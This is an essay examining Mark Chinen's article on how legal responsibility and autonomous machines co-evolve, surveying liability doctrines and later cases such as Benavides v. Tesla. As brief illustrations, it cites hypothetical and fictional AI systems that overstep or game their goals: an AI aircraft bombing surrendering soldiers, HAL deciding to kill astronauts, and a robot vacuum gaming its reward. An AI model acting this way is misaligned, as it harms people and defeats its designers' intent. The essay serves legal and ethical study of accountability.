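# Mark Chinen's "The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility" (2016)

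## The article's argument and its main ideas

*The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* (2016) is a law review article by Mark Chinen, a professor at Seattle University School of Law. It is about who should be held responsible when machines that make their own decisions, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, cause harm. Chinen argues that legal responsibility and autonomous machines will each change in response to the other, which he calls co-evolution. The more a machine decides for itself, the harder it becomes to blame a person for the result. This difficulty leads people to extend the idea of responsibility and to build machines that behave responsibly.

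The article appeared in volume 20 of the Virginia Journal of Law and Technology (pages 338 to 393), in an issue dated Fall 2016 with a 2017 copyright. Chinen came to the subject from international law. His curriculum vitae lists degrees in law and divinity and seven years at the Washington firm Covington & Burling before he joined Seattle University in 1996. He published a book on the same theme in 2019.

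Recent events partly explain the article's timing. Its first footnote mentions the death of a Tesla driver on May 7, 2016, which Chinen counts as the first in a self-driving vehicle. But he sets out to answer a challenge from Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology. In a 2014 article, Asaro called for theories of punishment, agency and responsibility that would fit "systems of humans and machines working together", so that large organizations of both could answer for their failures and reform. Chinen points out that Asaro chose this phrase rather than writing about humans *using* machines, and that it already credits the machines with a good deal of autonomy. Asaro also starts from the large organization, whereas most legal and moral theory starts from the individual person. Asaro was addressing ethicists, and Chinen applies the same demand to law.

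### Old tools and new problems

Chinen borrows the mechanism of co-evolution from *Cultural Software* (1998), by the legal scholar Jack Balkin. Balkin treats everything in human culture, from technology to legal concepts, as a kind of tool, and calls the tools with which people understand their world "cultural software". Such tools accumulate because people meet new situations with whatever tools they already have. They have many uses, including some that nobody foresaw. Balkin also calls them recursive, because using a tool changes the situation, and people then have to modify the tool to suit it.

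Self-driving cars show roughly how this would happen. Lawyers expect to apply product liability law to crashes because it is the existing law, so manufacturers design their cars with that liability in mind. Those cars then have accidents that the old rules fit badly. Lawyers propose new rules in response, and these affect the design of the next cars.

Chinen argues that law and autonomous machines influence each other, and that this began before the most sophisticated machines existed. Designers and policymakers already use present liability rules to decide what they can build, so in a sense, he writes, "existing law is permitting and guiding their development". He therefore rejects the familiar picture of technology running ahead while law tries to catch up, which he associates with Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots* (2013).

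Louis Wolcher, reviewing Balkin's *Cultural Software* for the Independent Review, complained that its metaphors were overworked and rested on shaky metaphysical foundations. That probably does little damage to Chinen's argument, which needs only some modest observations about how people reuse concepts, and those could hold even if Balkin's larger theory fails. A more serious worry is that the framework rules out so little. It counts changing a doctrine as modifying a tool and keeping a doctrine as reusing one, so it fits either decision a court might make. Chinen therefore needs a separate argument to show which way law and machines will develop.

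### The argument step by step

That argument depends on two parameters. One is the nexus between the machine and human activity, meaning how closely the machine's act connects to something a person did or wanted. The other is how autonomously the machine makes decisions. The nexus usually loosens as autonomy grows, but it can stay close even when autonomy is high. Chinen says, for example, that an officer who orders a very autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is obviously liable for that crime.

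In order, the steps are these:

1. When a machine causes harm, lawyers try to connect its act to a person or a group, using doctrines they already have (products liability, agency law, command responsibility and several more).
2. With some modification, those doctrines work relatively well for simple machines, and more or less well for sophisticated machines that are clearly carrying out somebody's will.
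3. Lawyers, like most moral philosophers, are comfortable making people liable for harm that is their own fault. They are much less comfortable with associational responsibility, where a person answers for a harm because of a tie to whoever or whatever caused it.
4. As machines become more autonomous, their acts have less to do with any human decision, and blaming a human becomes harder to defend. Humans also become less able to supervise the machines, so the threat of liability does less to make anyone careful.
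5. Punishing the machine is no substitute, because it cannot feel a sanction.
6. Society must therefore accept more associational responsibility, or else let manufacturers, owners and users slip out of the law's reach.
7. Many people will find associational responsibility hard to accept. Effort will shift toward designing machines that do less harm, and eventually toward machines with something like a motive to behave well.
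8. If the designers succeed, their success will strengthen the calls to treat machines as moral agents, that is, as beings one can praise or blame for what they do. Practical arguments for giving machines legal personhood will push the same way, and so will the human habit of seeing persons in machines.

In the last step, Chinen predicts what people will demand for machines, but he does not claim that the machines will deserve it. He also words the prediction in two ways. In the introduction he writes of calls to grant machines legal and moral *rights*, and in the abstract and conclusion of calls to treat them as moral *agents*. An argument for one need not support the other, since a newborn, for example, has rights but is not blamed for anything. Step 7 is a forecast about public attitudes that rests mostly on Chinen's own judgment. He presents it that way, writing that beliefs about individual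 responsibility seem to him so fundamental that change will come only "at the margins".

The argument assumes, as Chinen says in a footnote, that the sophistication of machines has no upper bound. His reason is political. Governments could limit the machines, but he thinks this is unlikely in the near term because their perceived advantages are large and the threat to most individuals is diffuse. This is a reason to expect few legal limits, but it leaves open whether there are technical ones. The early steps would still hold if there were a technical limit, but the final two would be hard to sustain if machines could never acquire anything resembling a motive.

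Chinen also concludes from this assumption that the problem of responsibility goes away at the far end of the scale, where machines have the same legal status as humans. Courts could then treat a machine like any other individual who works in a large system. The problem remains for machines in the middle, which are too independent for anyone to attribute their acts to people but too limited to take the blame themselves.

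### Autonomy and the responsibility gap

Chinen takes his definition of autonomy from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom the article misnames Peter. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) defines an agent as autonomous when its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends. A fully autonomous agent has also, in some sense, chosen those ends by reasoning from its own past experience. Soldiers usually mean far less by the word when they call a missile autonomous because it finds its own way to the target. Sparrow thinks such missiles raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

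Sparrow infers from the definition that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. His test case is an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and has reasons for doing so. Sparrow considers putting the programmer, the commanding officer, or the machine on trial, and finds none of these options satisfactory. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

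If "autonomous" means that the act belongs to the agent and no one else, a responsibility gap follows almost automatically, and the open question is whether any machine meets that definition. Sparrow declines to answer it, but he expects even very advanced machines to fall in a gray area between systems whose behavior is determined and full moral agents. Chinen takes from him the idea of a sliding scale, on which the more autonomous a machine is, the less its makers and commanders seem to deserve the blame. He also notes that Sparrow's conclusion does not carry over to law. Where everything is legal unless some rule forbids it, the absence of a responsible person doesn't make a machine illegal to build, so people may go on building it, and its victims may have no one to hold to account.

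The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) credit with introducing the problem in 2004. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argues that a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternative actions. The manufacturer of an ordinary product transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the product will do. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns the house down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because nobody can specify in advance everything it will do. Matthias defines the gap as those machine actions for which the usual ways of assigning responsibility offend our sense of justice, because "nobody has enough control over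 the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. A survey article, *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap more generally as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading moral theories can assign to people and how much our firm intuitions suggest somebody should bear.

Chinen cites Matthias in a footnote as sharing Sparrow's concern, but overlooks an important difference between them. Sparrow's responsibility gap opens because the machine has its own ends, while Matthias requires only that humans have lost control, and says outright that it doesn't matter whether the machine is really intelligent. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A gap of Matthias's kind could therefore open quite early, with machines that no one would call moral agents, so it supports the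 middle of Chinen's argument much better than the end.

### The rover, the mousetrap and the trustee

The article tests these ideas on three machines. One, taken from Matthias, is a Mars rover that learns from the ground it crosses. After each crossing, it stores a video image with an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and the next time it sees similar ground it can decide whether to go around. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented. The rover's decision depended on facts it gathered after landing. People designed the rover and sent it to Mars, but none of them made the decision or knew the facts behind it.

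The rover example is weaker evidence for a responsibility gap than it looks. Matthias has an earlier version, which Chinen does not retell, in which a technician steers an ordinary remote-controlled rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. That rover also falls into a hole, and Matthias says that nobody is responsible there either and that society absorbs the cost. So whether the rover can learn doesn't change the answer. A lost rover also doesn't injure anybody. Another of Matthias's cases would have suited a lawyer better. In it, a robot dog learns that it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child.

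The mousetrap example comes from Patrick Hew, who argues the other side in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014). Hew defines intelligence as anything that closes a loop from sensors to effectors without human intervention, which includes a mousetrap. Nobody blames a mousetrap, though, because people outside it supplied the rule it follows. Hew holds that the same is true of every foreseeable technology, so humans keep all the responsibility. For a machine to earn praise, he says, its rules and the mechanism that produces them must not be supplied entirely by humans. A training procedure that engineers wrote therefore counts against the machine, even if no engineer chose what it learned.

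Chinen calls this argument "in a sense" unanswerable, and compares it with the old claim that physics or God determines everything people do. One can always go back another step and find a human. He asks whether it should matter that a system is ten generations removed from its corporate manufacturer instead of one, and reports that for Hew it does not. The mousetrap example leaves open which human is responsible, so "humans retain full responsibility" doesn't help a judge who has to name one. Chinen quotes Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen on the hundreds of engineers who contribute to a modern computer, none of whom may fully understand how the whole will respond to new inputs.

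Chinen discusses an example from a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum, in which a program manages trusts and can refer difficult decisions to a human backup. If the program runs thousands of trusts and refers only a few decisions, or none, Solum finds it strange to say that the real trustee is an unidentified person who has never had any contact with the trust. Chinen supposes that the program, after managing thousands of trusts without mishap, makes a mistake that would count as malpractice. He says it seems "somewhat strained" to hold the human responsible for it.

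A good record doesn't settle whether somebody should pay, even though it does seem strained to *blame* the backup. An employer whose most reliable clerk makes a first mistake after twenty years may still owe the customer compensation. The trustee example helps somewhat with moral appraisal, but much less with deciding who owes the beneficiary money.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Several writers deny that autonomous machines necessarily create a responsibility gap. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), from a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that causal involvement, the ability to weigh reasons and decide, and relevant knowledge are jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, even without control over what happens afterward. Its example is a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. He could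 not control the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knowingly took the risk. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or an owner who rides in a self-driving car, knows what *kinds* of accident can happen and accepts responsibility by going ahead. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable.

The epileptic driver is a good counterexample to Matthias's condition as he states it, but it is less clear that the case extends to ordinary users. We blame the driver largely because he did something more dangerous than the alternatives. Chinen expects self-driving cars to become safer than human drivers eventually. Once they are, choosing one is the careful thing to do, and it would be odd to say the owner "took a risk" by not driving herself.

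John Zerilli (2022) makes the legal objection in a *Book Review* of Simon Chesterman's *We, the Robots* for the Sydney Law Review. He does not discuss Chinen, but the objection applies to Chinen's article as well. Zerilli thinks that someone can almost always be held liable under existing tort law, often even when no one in the chain of events was at fault. He argues that a machine's independence doesn't break the chain of causation, just as a human third party's act doesn't when that kind of act was reasonably foreseeable. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose programmer rewards it for keeping its front sensors away from objects, so it learns to travel backwards and bumps into the furniture. Nobody predicted that exact behavior, but Zerilli thinks this kind of failure is typical of learning machines and well within what the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

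Chinen has an answer to the point about foresight. He says in a footnote that many things are foreseeable, so a judgment that a risk was foreseeable is really a judgment about who should bear it. A court that calls the backward vacuum cleaner foreseeable has decided that the manufacturer should pay, but it still has to explain why. Chinen could add that, according to step 3, lawyers are uneasy about liability without fault. Even if courts will find a defendant, as Zerilli is confident they will, it doesn't follow that they will be comfortable doing so.

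But this reply strongly challenges step 3. If courts have long made companies pay for harm without asking whether any individual was to blame, and few people object, then the discomfort is milder than the argument requires. Chinen partly concedes this. Discussing the Challenger space shuttle disaster, he says that the problem becomes salient only if society wants to look past the corporations that built the parts, to the individual engineers and the officials who ordered the launch. A compensation claim often doesn't require looking that far. Criminal law is different because a war crimes trial needs a guilty person, and even Zerilli grants that autonomous weapons make prosecution difficult. But he doubts that this difficulty should decide whether to use them. He would prefer a low probability of being killed by a machine to a high probability of being killed by someone who had wrestled with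 their conscience.

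## How the article treats existing liability law

Chinen surveys existing law through three situations in which a machine does something nobody wanted. A self-driving car hits a person, a program run by an online business makes a contract the business did not authorize, and an autonomous weapon fails to distinguish civilians from soldiers. He mostly reports other legal scholars' work from the previous five years, and they disagree about how well the existing doctrines will work.

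### The self-driving car

Driver error causes most road accidents. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, whom Chinen cites, point out that self-driving cars will largely remove this cause, so victims will turn to the companies that designed the car. These victims will probably rely on products liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing mistake, or poor warnings. As Shrestha explains in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither*, a manufacturing defect affects only some units of a product, whereas a design defect is in all of them. Cars of the same model run much the same software, so lawsuits over their decisions will mostly be about design.

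American courts have two tests for defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and if not using that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognize an overturned truck. A jury applying the consumer expectations test would consider whether ordinary buyers expect such a car to recognize one. With a new kind of machine, buyers may have few expectations beyond those they got from advertising. Under the alternative design test, the victim would have to describe different software that would have avoided the truck without making the car worse in other ways.

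Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who published a book on the law of artificial agents in 2011, doubt that many victims will manage this. They add that users must configure some machines, so the manufacturer can argue that the user broke the chain of causation. They think victims have the best chance when the damage is catastrophic and the program is part of a physical object. Asaro, the philosopher whose challenge Chinen takes up, also fears that courts will find it hard to tell whether a manufacturer took proper care. Like Matthias, he attributes the difficulty to machines that keep learning after their release (*The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, 2016).

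This may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. The manufacturer chose to sell a machine that keeps learning, and a victim could propose the same machine with the learning switched off, or with limits on where it operates. Neither proposal requires explaining why the software made a particular decision. Shrestha still thinks courts will need a new approach. She would keep the ordinary rules for machines that carry out programmed tasks. When a machine's own judgment causes harm, she would have courts weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the decision, and sometimes hold neither liable.

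Some scholars prefer agency law, the rules on when one party (the principal) is bound by or liable for the acts of another (the agent). On this view, a self-driving car is like a chauffeur, and its owner is liable for harm it causes while driving her around. But a principal can escape liability if the agent was on a "frolic", meaning it was acting for its own purposes. In Asaro's example, the employer pays if a delivery driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, but the driver pays if he has taken the truck to visit a friend.

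If a car went on a frolic, this rule would leave the victim with nobody to sue, because a car has no money. Chinen responds by going back to the manufacturer, which designed a car capable of exceeding its authority. The hardest cases under agency law would then return to products liability. It's also unclear how often a car could go on a frolic. A car that mistakes a truck for open road is doing its job badly, and principals are normally liable for that. To go on a frolic, it would need some purpose of its own, which today's accidents don't involve.

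### The unauthorized contract

Agency law seems better suited to online shopping. When a customer buys something from a website, the owner usually has no intention regarding that particular sale. Chopra and White say the owner knows only the rules that the program applies. They therefore rely on apparent authority, which binds a principal whose conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. A business that puts up a website with a checkout page invites customers to think that the program can sell to them, so the business must honor the sale even if it knew nothing about it.

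A business bears the loss from its program's mistake only if the customer could reasonably believe that the business authorized the sale. If an error causes the program to offer a $2,000 laptop for $2, the customer can't reasonably believe this, so the customer bears the loss. If the program offers it for $1,700, the customer has no reason to be suspicious, so the business bears the loss. This test is workable and doesn't require anyone to decide what the program "intended".

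The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, requires an agent to be a "person", which includes human beings, organizations, governments and anything else with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A computer program has no such capacity, so it cannot be an agent under this definition. Chopra and White accept that the law would have to change to make it one. The definition also excludes the chauffeur car, so applying agency law to its traffic accidents would require the same change.

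Ugo Pagallo also favors agency law for online contracts, but he thinks it will work less well when an autonomous trading system causes enormous losses. In his view, a person who delegates some authority to such a system isn't automatically responsible for everything it does. He argues that people have a claim not to be ruined financially by their robots' decisions. A court that accepted this claim would protect the owner by leaving the loss with whoever traded with the robot.

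### The weapon that strikes civilians

Existing law fits the military case worst. The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to use force proportionately. When they fail, prosecutors look for a guilty soldier or officer, since they can't put the weapon on trial. Command responsibility can make a military superior liable for war crimes that subordinates commit, but several commentators doubt that it would work for autonomous weapons. Criminal liability requires a guilty state of mind, and an officer may have had no idea that the weapon would attack civilians. The rule also requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine that cannot form an intention probably can't commit one.

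Christopher Toscano disagrees. He expects humans to stay involved in the use of these weapons in the near term, so there will be someone to hold responsible under existing law. He adds that the weapons constantly record data, which could make it easier to investigate what a commander did.

If no officer is guilty of a war crime involving an autonomous weapon, the fallback is the international law of state responsibility. The state deployed the weapon as part of its official functions, so the weapon's acts count as the state's own. Chinen compares this with strict liability for self-driving cars. State responsibility helps with compensation, but reparations don't punish any individual, so people who want someone punished for the crime will still be dissatisfied.

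### Vladek's proposal and the problem of fairness

David Vladek, a law professor, made a more ambitious proposal for self-driving cars in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). He thinks existing rules are enough when humans are evidently involved in a machine's decisions, but that difficulties begin with fully autonomous machines. His example is HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Vladek argues that by the time HAL decides to kill the astronauts, it is no longer anyone's agent.

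Chinen reports that Vladek would make the manufacturer of a self-driving car strictly liable, meaning liable even if it was not at fault. American lawyers already call much of products liability strict, but a victim still has to prove a defect. Testing for one by looking for a reasonable alternative design comes close to asking whether the manufacturer made a bad choice. Vladek's rule would therefore matter most when nobody can identify a mistake.

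Vladek concedes that this could be unfair to the manufacturer, since the real cause may be a supplier's sensor or a contractor's code. He would let the manufacturer recover part of the cost from those companies through "common enterprise" liability, under which courts could hold several parties jointly liable because they pursued a common aim, without working out what each one did. He would use it where it is "impossible or impracticable to assign fault to a specific person".

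Chinen objects that this widens the fairness problem. The manufacturer at least sold the car, but a programmer who wrote one component and did nothing wrong would now have to contribute because she took part in the same project. Chinen calls responsibility based on this kind of tie associational responsibility. He also worries that people will have less reason to be careful if they will pay for other people's mistakes anyway.

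The objection is stronger when individual programmers are held liable than when companies are. A supplier can negotiate in advance over who will cover accidents and charge for the risk, which an individual engineer can rarely do. Chinen himself notes the economic argument that strict liability makes dangerous products more expensive, so some customers switch to safer ones. That argument doesn't depend on guilt, and a company that has already charged for the risk has little reason to object when it has to pay.

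Asaro has a more practical worry about strict liability. Large companies may absorb an uncertain risk, but small developers and open-source projects may not be able to, so useful machines might never reach the market. Rules that let victims recover everything from the richest defendant would also encourage manufacturers to stop customers from modifying their products. The machines would then change in response to the law, as Chinen predicts, but in a way few people would want.

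### Treating a group as one person

Chinen concludes more broadly from these doctrines that although law often deals with groups, lawyers tend to treat each group as an individual when they discuss responsibility. Products liability treats a manufacturer with thousands of employees as a single defendant. Contract law focuses on two parties, and international law treats the state as "a monolithic whole". Even regulators, whose rules reach into almost every part of society, usually enforce them against one person or one company at a time. Doctrines that link people's responsibility, such as conspiracy, are controversial in some countries for giving too little weight to individual guilt.

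Chinen suspects that this habit will cause trouble once large systems of people and machines work together. Following Wallach, he says the investigation of the 1986 Challenger disaster showed how hard it is to find who or what is to blame when a complex system fails. But he says this difficulty matters only if society wants to hold individuals within the corporations responsible, not just the corporations themselves.

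Chinen accepts that this problem can arise without autonomous machines. He says one can assess how well the law handles complex systems without considering such machines.

Corporate liability weakens Chinen's thesis as it applies to compensation. If a court can order the manufacturer to pay as a unit, it doesn't matter much whether the fatal decision came from an engineer or from software, and a more autonomous machine doesn't necessarily leave the victim worse off. Corporate liability is already a form of responsibility by association, because shareholders lose money over decisions they had no part in. Chinen's prediction that people will resist responsibility by association is more plausible when the person paying is a named individual.

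The thesis is stronger where treating the group as a unit fails. A victim may face a dozen companies that blame one another, or a manufacturer that has gone bankrupt. A company can also pay damages year after year without anyone inside it working more carefully. Asaro wanted organizations to reform when they fail, and paying damages doesn't guarantee that.

### What courts and legislators had done by late 2026

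By late 2026, lawmakers and judges had mostly reused products liability, as Chinen expected, and in places had extended it, most clearly for software. Chopra and White had expected victims to do best when a program was part of a physical object, and American lawyers long disputed whether software on its own was a product at all. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations. This early ruling by one trial judge did not settle the matter for other courts. The line between design and expression may also be hard to draw, since a chatbot's design is largely how it talks.

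The European Union made the change by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Victims do not have to prove fault, but they must prove a defect and that it caused their harm. A court may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which eases the problem that worried Asaro, Chopra and White. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

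In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims bring claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after negotiations stalled. This left the EU with new rules for liability without fault but no common rules for AI claims based on fault. That outcome is hard to square with Chinen's view that lawyers are more comfortable with personal fault, although the proposal failed more because of politics than because of theories of responsibility.

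The most informative American case is *Benavides v. Tesla*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out the facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The Tesla's sensors had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but the car did not sound a warning or use its emergency brakes.

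Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who admitted that he was responsible for watching the road. Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times in three months, but after a lockout he could turn it back on by shifting into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the judge let the jury consider two design defects. Drivers could use Autopilot where it was not meant to work, such as on a two-lane road with crossing traffic, and the car did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

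In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending in July.

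Part of the dispute is whether the jury stretched the law. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that upholding the verdict would "dramatically expand" Florida's law. It lists the technologies that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. According to the brief, none was standard in 2019, and ordinary consumers would not have expected them. The brief also argues that a car that brakes for more hazards may brake for imaginary ones, putting the car behind at risk.

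The jury used the two familiar tests, so the Chamber's complaint is mainly about how it applied them. The Chamber's point about braking is fair. The arguments for restricting where Autopilot works and for monitoring drivers seem stronger because, as the District Court recounts, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended both kinds of safeguard after investigating an earlier fatal crash. Tesla contends that the federal road safety regulator rejected those recommendations. These two proposals also avoided the difficulty Chopra and White foresaw, since they would limit what the driver could do and require no new theory of how the software should make decisions.

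*Benavides* is still a weak test of Chinen's main argument. Autopilot in 2019 needed constant human supervision, so it belongs near the bottom of his scale of autonomy. The jury found fault with both the driver and the company, and nobody had to accept responsibility merely by association. The jury also treated Tesla as a single defendant, without dividing its 33% share of the fault among the people who designed Autopilot.

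The case does show manufacturers and their allies trying to change the law in return. Marchant and Lindor had suggested years earlier that carmakers might need protection from liability. Ifeng Technology (2026), a Chinese news site, reported that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

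It's harder to tell how much verdicts change the machines. The Chamber warns that large awards will make companies abandon safety features. The research Chinen cites on tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, is mixed. Gary Schwartz concluded in 1994 that tort law does something significant to encourage safety, whereas Paul Rubin thinks consumers' preference for safer products matters more. In Tesla's case, a regulator's findings led to a recall before the trial, and even then the company did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

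Chinen expected individual cases, along with legislation, to resolve much of the debate over existing doctrines, but cases can do this only if they reach a judgment. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California while on Autopilot, killing the car's driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, describes settling as the company's usual practice. The judge had already ruled that the name "Autopilot" was plausibly misleading, and a trial would have put Elon Musk's claims about the system before a jury. Instead, the family received a confidential settlement, and there was no verdict for other courts to consult.

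## Spreading responsibility among people, or placing it in machines

When a machine causes harm that nobody intended, society can hold the people connected with the machine responsible, or it can try to build machines that can be held responsible themselves. Chinen finds that no theory fully justifies the first option, so he expects a lot of effort to go into the second.

### From the group to its members

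Chinen explains resistance to associational responsibility with a distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson's essay *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996). For Watson, people *are* responsible for conduct that expresses their own ends and commitments, and others may judge them by it. *Holding* people responsible goes further and means making demands on them or punishing them. Watson thinks sanctions are unfair unless people had a reasonable opportunity to avoid them.

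A driver who speeds past a school is responsible in both senses. His speed shows how little he cares about the children, and he could have avoided the fine by slowing down. But if an engineer did careful work on a self-driving car that later hits someone, the crash reveals nothing about her commitments, and she had no real opportunity to prevent it.

Philosophers who write about group responsibility have looked for something that would connect such a person to the harm. According to Chinen, most agree that a group's guilt doesn't pass to its members automatically. They usually point to a goal the members share or a benefit they receive.

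Suppose a manufacturer, a software company and a freelance engineer build a self-driving car, and it kills a pedestrian although none of them made a mistake. They shared the goal of producing the car. Courts hold conspirators liable for one another's acts, but conspirators share a criminal goal, and producing this car is lawful and probably desirable. Chinen adds that arguing that all three foresaw some deaths would base their liability on foresight rather than on the shared goal. People can also share a goal and disagree about the means. If one soldier commits a war crime, courts don't convict the rest of the unit merely for sharing the mission. Ian Lee, a legal scholar, would treat collaborators as a team whose members answer for one another, but it will always be debatable whether a loose chain of contractors is a team.

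The three also made money from the car, but Chinen objects to making them share its costs for that reason. Members of a group rarely benefit equally, he argues, and the costs can be far larger than the benefit. The engineer might have earned $20,000 but face a share of a judgment worth millions. The car's owner benefited from it too, so by the same argument she would also have to share the costs. Chinen also draws on Mark Reiff's point that receiving a benefit is a different wrong from causing the harm.

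Chinen tests the two grounds separately, but they look stronger together. All three chose to join a profitable project that they knew would put strangers at some risk. They could have declined or bought insurance first, so they had something like the opportunity Watson asks for. That is a decent reason for them to pay, though it hardly makes them guilty.

The philosopher Avia Pasternak makes a similar distinction. She would let a group's members share the cost of compensating its victims but not its punishment, because only punishment expresses condemnation. Chinen answers in a footnote that "the problems are analytically the same", since either way someone bears the consequences of another's act. He seems to dismiss the difference too quickly, because people can insure against having to pay compensation, and paying it doesn't mark them as wrongdoers.

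### A larger agent or a wider pool

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argues that when an action is possible only with a machine's help, the agent is the human and the machine together, which he calls an extended agency. He thinks this explains why a person's responsibilities grow when she moves from a bicycle to a car, and again if she becomes president and receives the nuclear codes.

Chinen has some sympathy for the idea that a person and a machine can form an "extended agency". People who live closely with machines might come to see them as part of themselves, and might not resent answering for what the machines do. But only the human will feel a penalty, and she may have had no control over the machine. He also wonders how close the tie between person and machine has to be. Someone joins one extended agency by getting into a car and another by sitting down at a computer, and some of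 these last only minutes. If a brief one does great damage, he expects people to go back to looking for a human to blame.

The worry about brief agencies seems manageable, since someone who rents a car for an afternoon can already be liable for a crash. The worry about penalties is more serious, because Hanson explains who acted, but a court also has to decide who pays, and a car has no money to pay damages.

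No-fault insurance compensates the victim from a common pool whether or not anyone did wrong, so there is no need to settle who acted. Chinen sees the appeal, but he says an injury alone doesn't explain why people who didn't cause it should pay for it. The contributors also need a fair way to divide the cost. Pasternak considers proportional shares fairest but sometimes hard to calculate, so she settles on equal shares, which Chinen regards as a compromise. Insurance can also make people less careful.

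Chinen's most interesting objection is that victims may need more than money. He cites a survey of 934 road-trauma survivors in a no-fault system, which found that those who blamed someone else for their injuries recovered less well. But everyone surveyed had much the same access to compensation, and none had gone through a fault-based system, so the result can't show that holding someone responsible would have helped. Chinen admits that this is unclear. Another study he cites found more depression among people who thought a crash was their own fault.

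Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin later proposed "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", a scheme in which manufacturers of driverless cars would pay for injuries without any finding of fault. The contributors would be the companies that sell the cars, which partly explains why they should pay. *Commuting to Mars*, a reply in the Virginia Law Review Online, calls the plan sensible for the way people use cars today, but warns that it could stop working if that changes.

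### Employers who answer for their workers

Employer liability is hard to reconcile with the discomfort Chinen describes. The company in Asaro's example pays for its delivery driver's accident even if it chose and trained him well. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer".

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, applies the rule to AI. She would make the human or company behind a system strictly liable for the damage it does. That party can buy insurance, choose its systems carefully and monitor them, while the system can never pay. Strict liability also encourages the owner to consider how much to use a risky system, whereas a negligence rule mainly encourages using it carefully. Lior also thinks AI systems can never go on a frolic, because they exist only to carry out tasks humans assign.

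Chinen grants that a principal and an agent usually share aims and benefits, so sharing responsibility generally seems appropriate. But he doesn't explain why people calmly accept employer liability if responsibility by association troubles them so much.

One of Lior's footnotes offers some support for Chinen. It quotes a 2004 Wisconsin decision, *Kerl v. Rasmussen*, which called employer liability "an exception to our fault-based liability system". The court said it applies only where the principal controls the agent's physical conduct or has the right to control it. If so, the case for making owners pay should weaken as owners lose control of their machines. Lior says the analogy may no longer hold once AI systems outgrow the purposes people give them.

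But a delivery driver is already far more autonomous than any car. His employer assigns his work, trains him and can dismiss him, without controlling each turn of the wheel. A company that runs self-driving taxis similarly decides where they drive and whether they drive at all. Greater autonomy therefore doesn't by itself make it unfair for the company to pay. Still, a driver can take some of the blame himself, unlike a taxi, and this difference supports Chinen's view.

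### Rules, learning and a $6 fine

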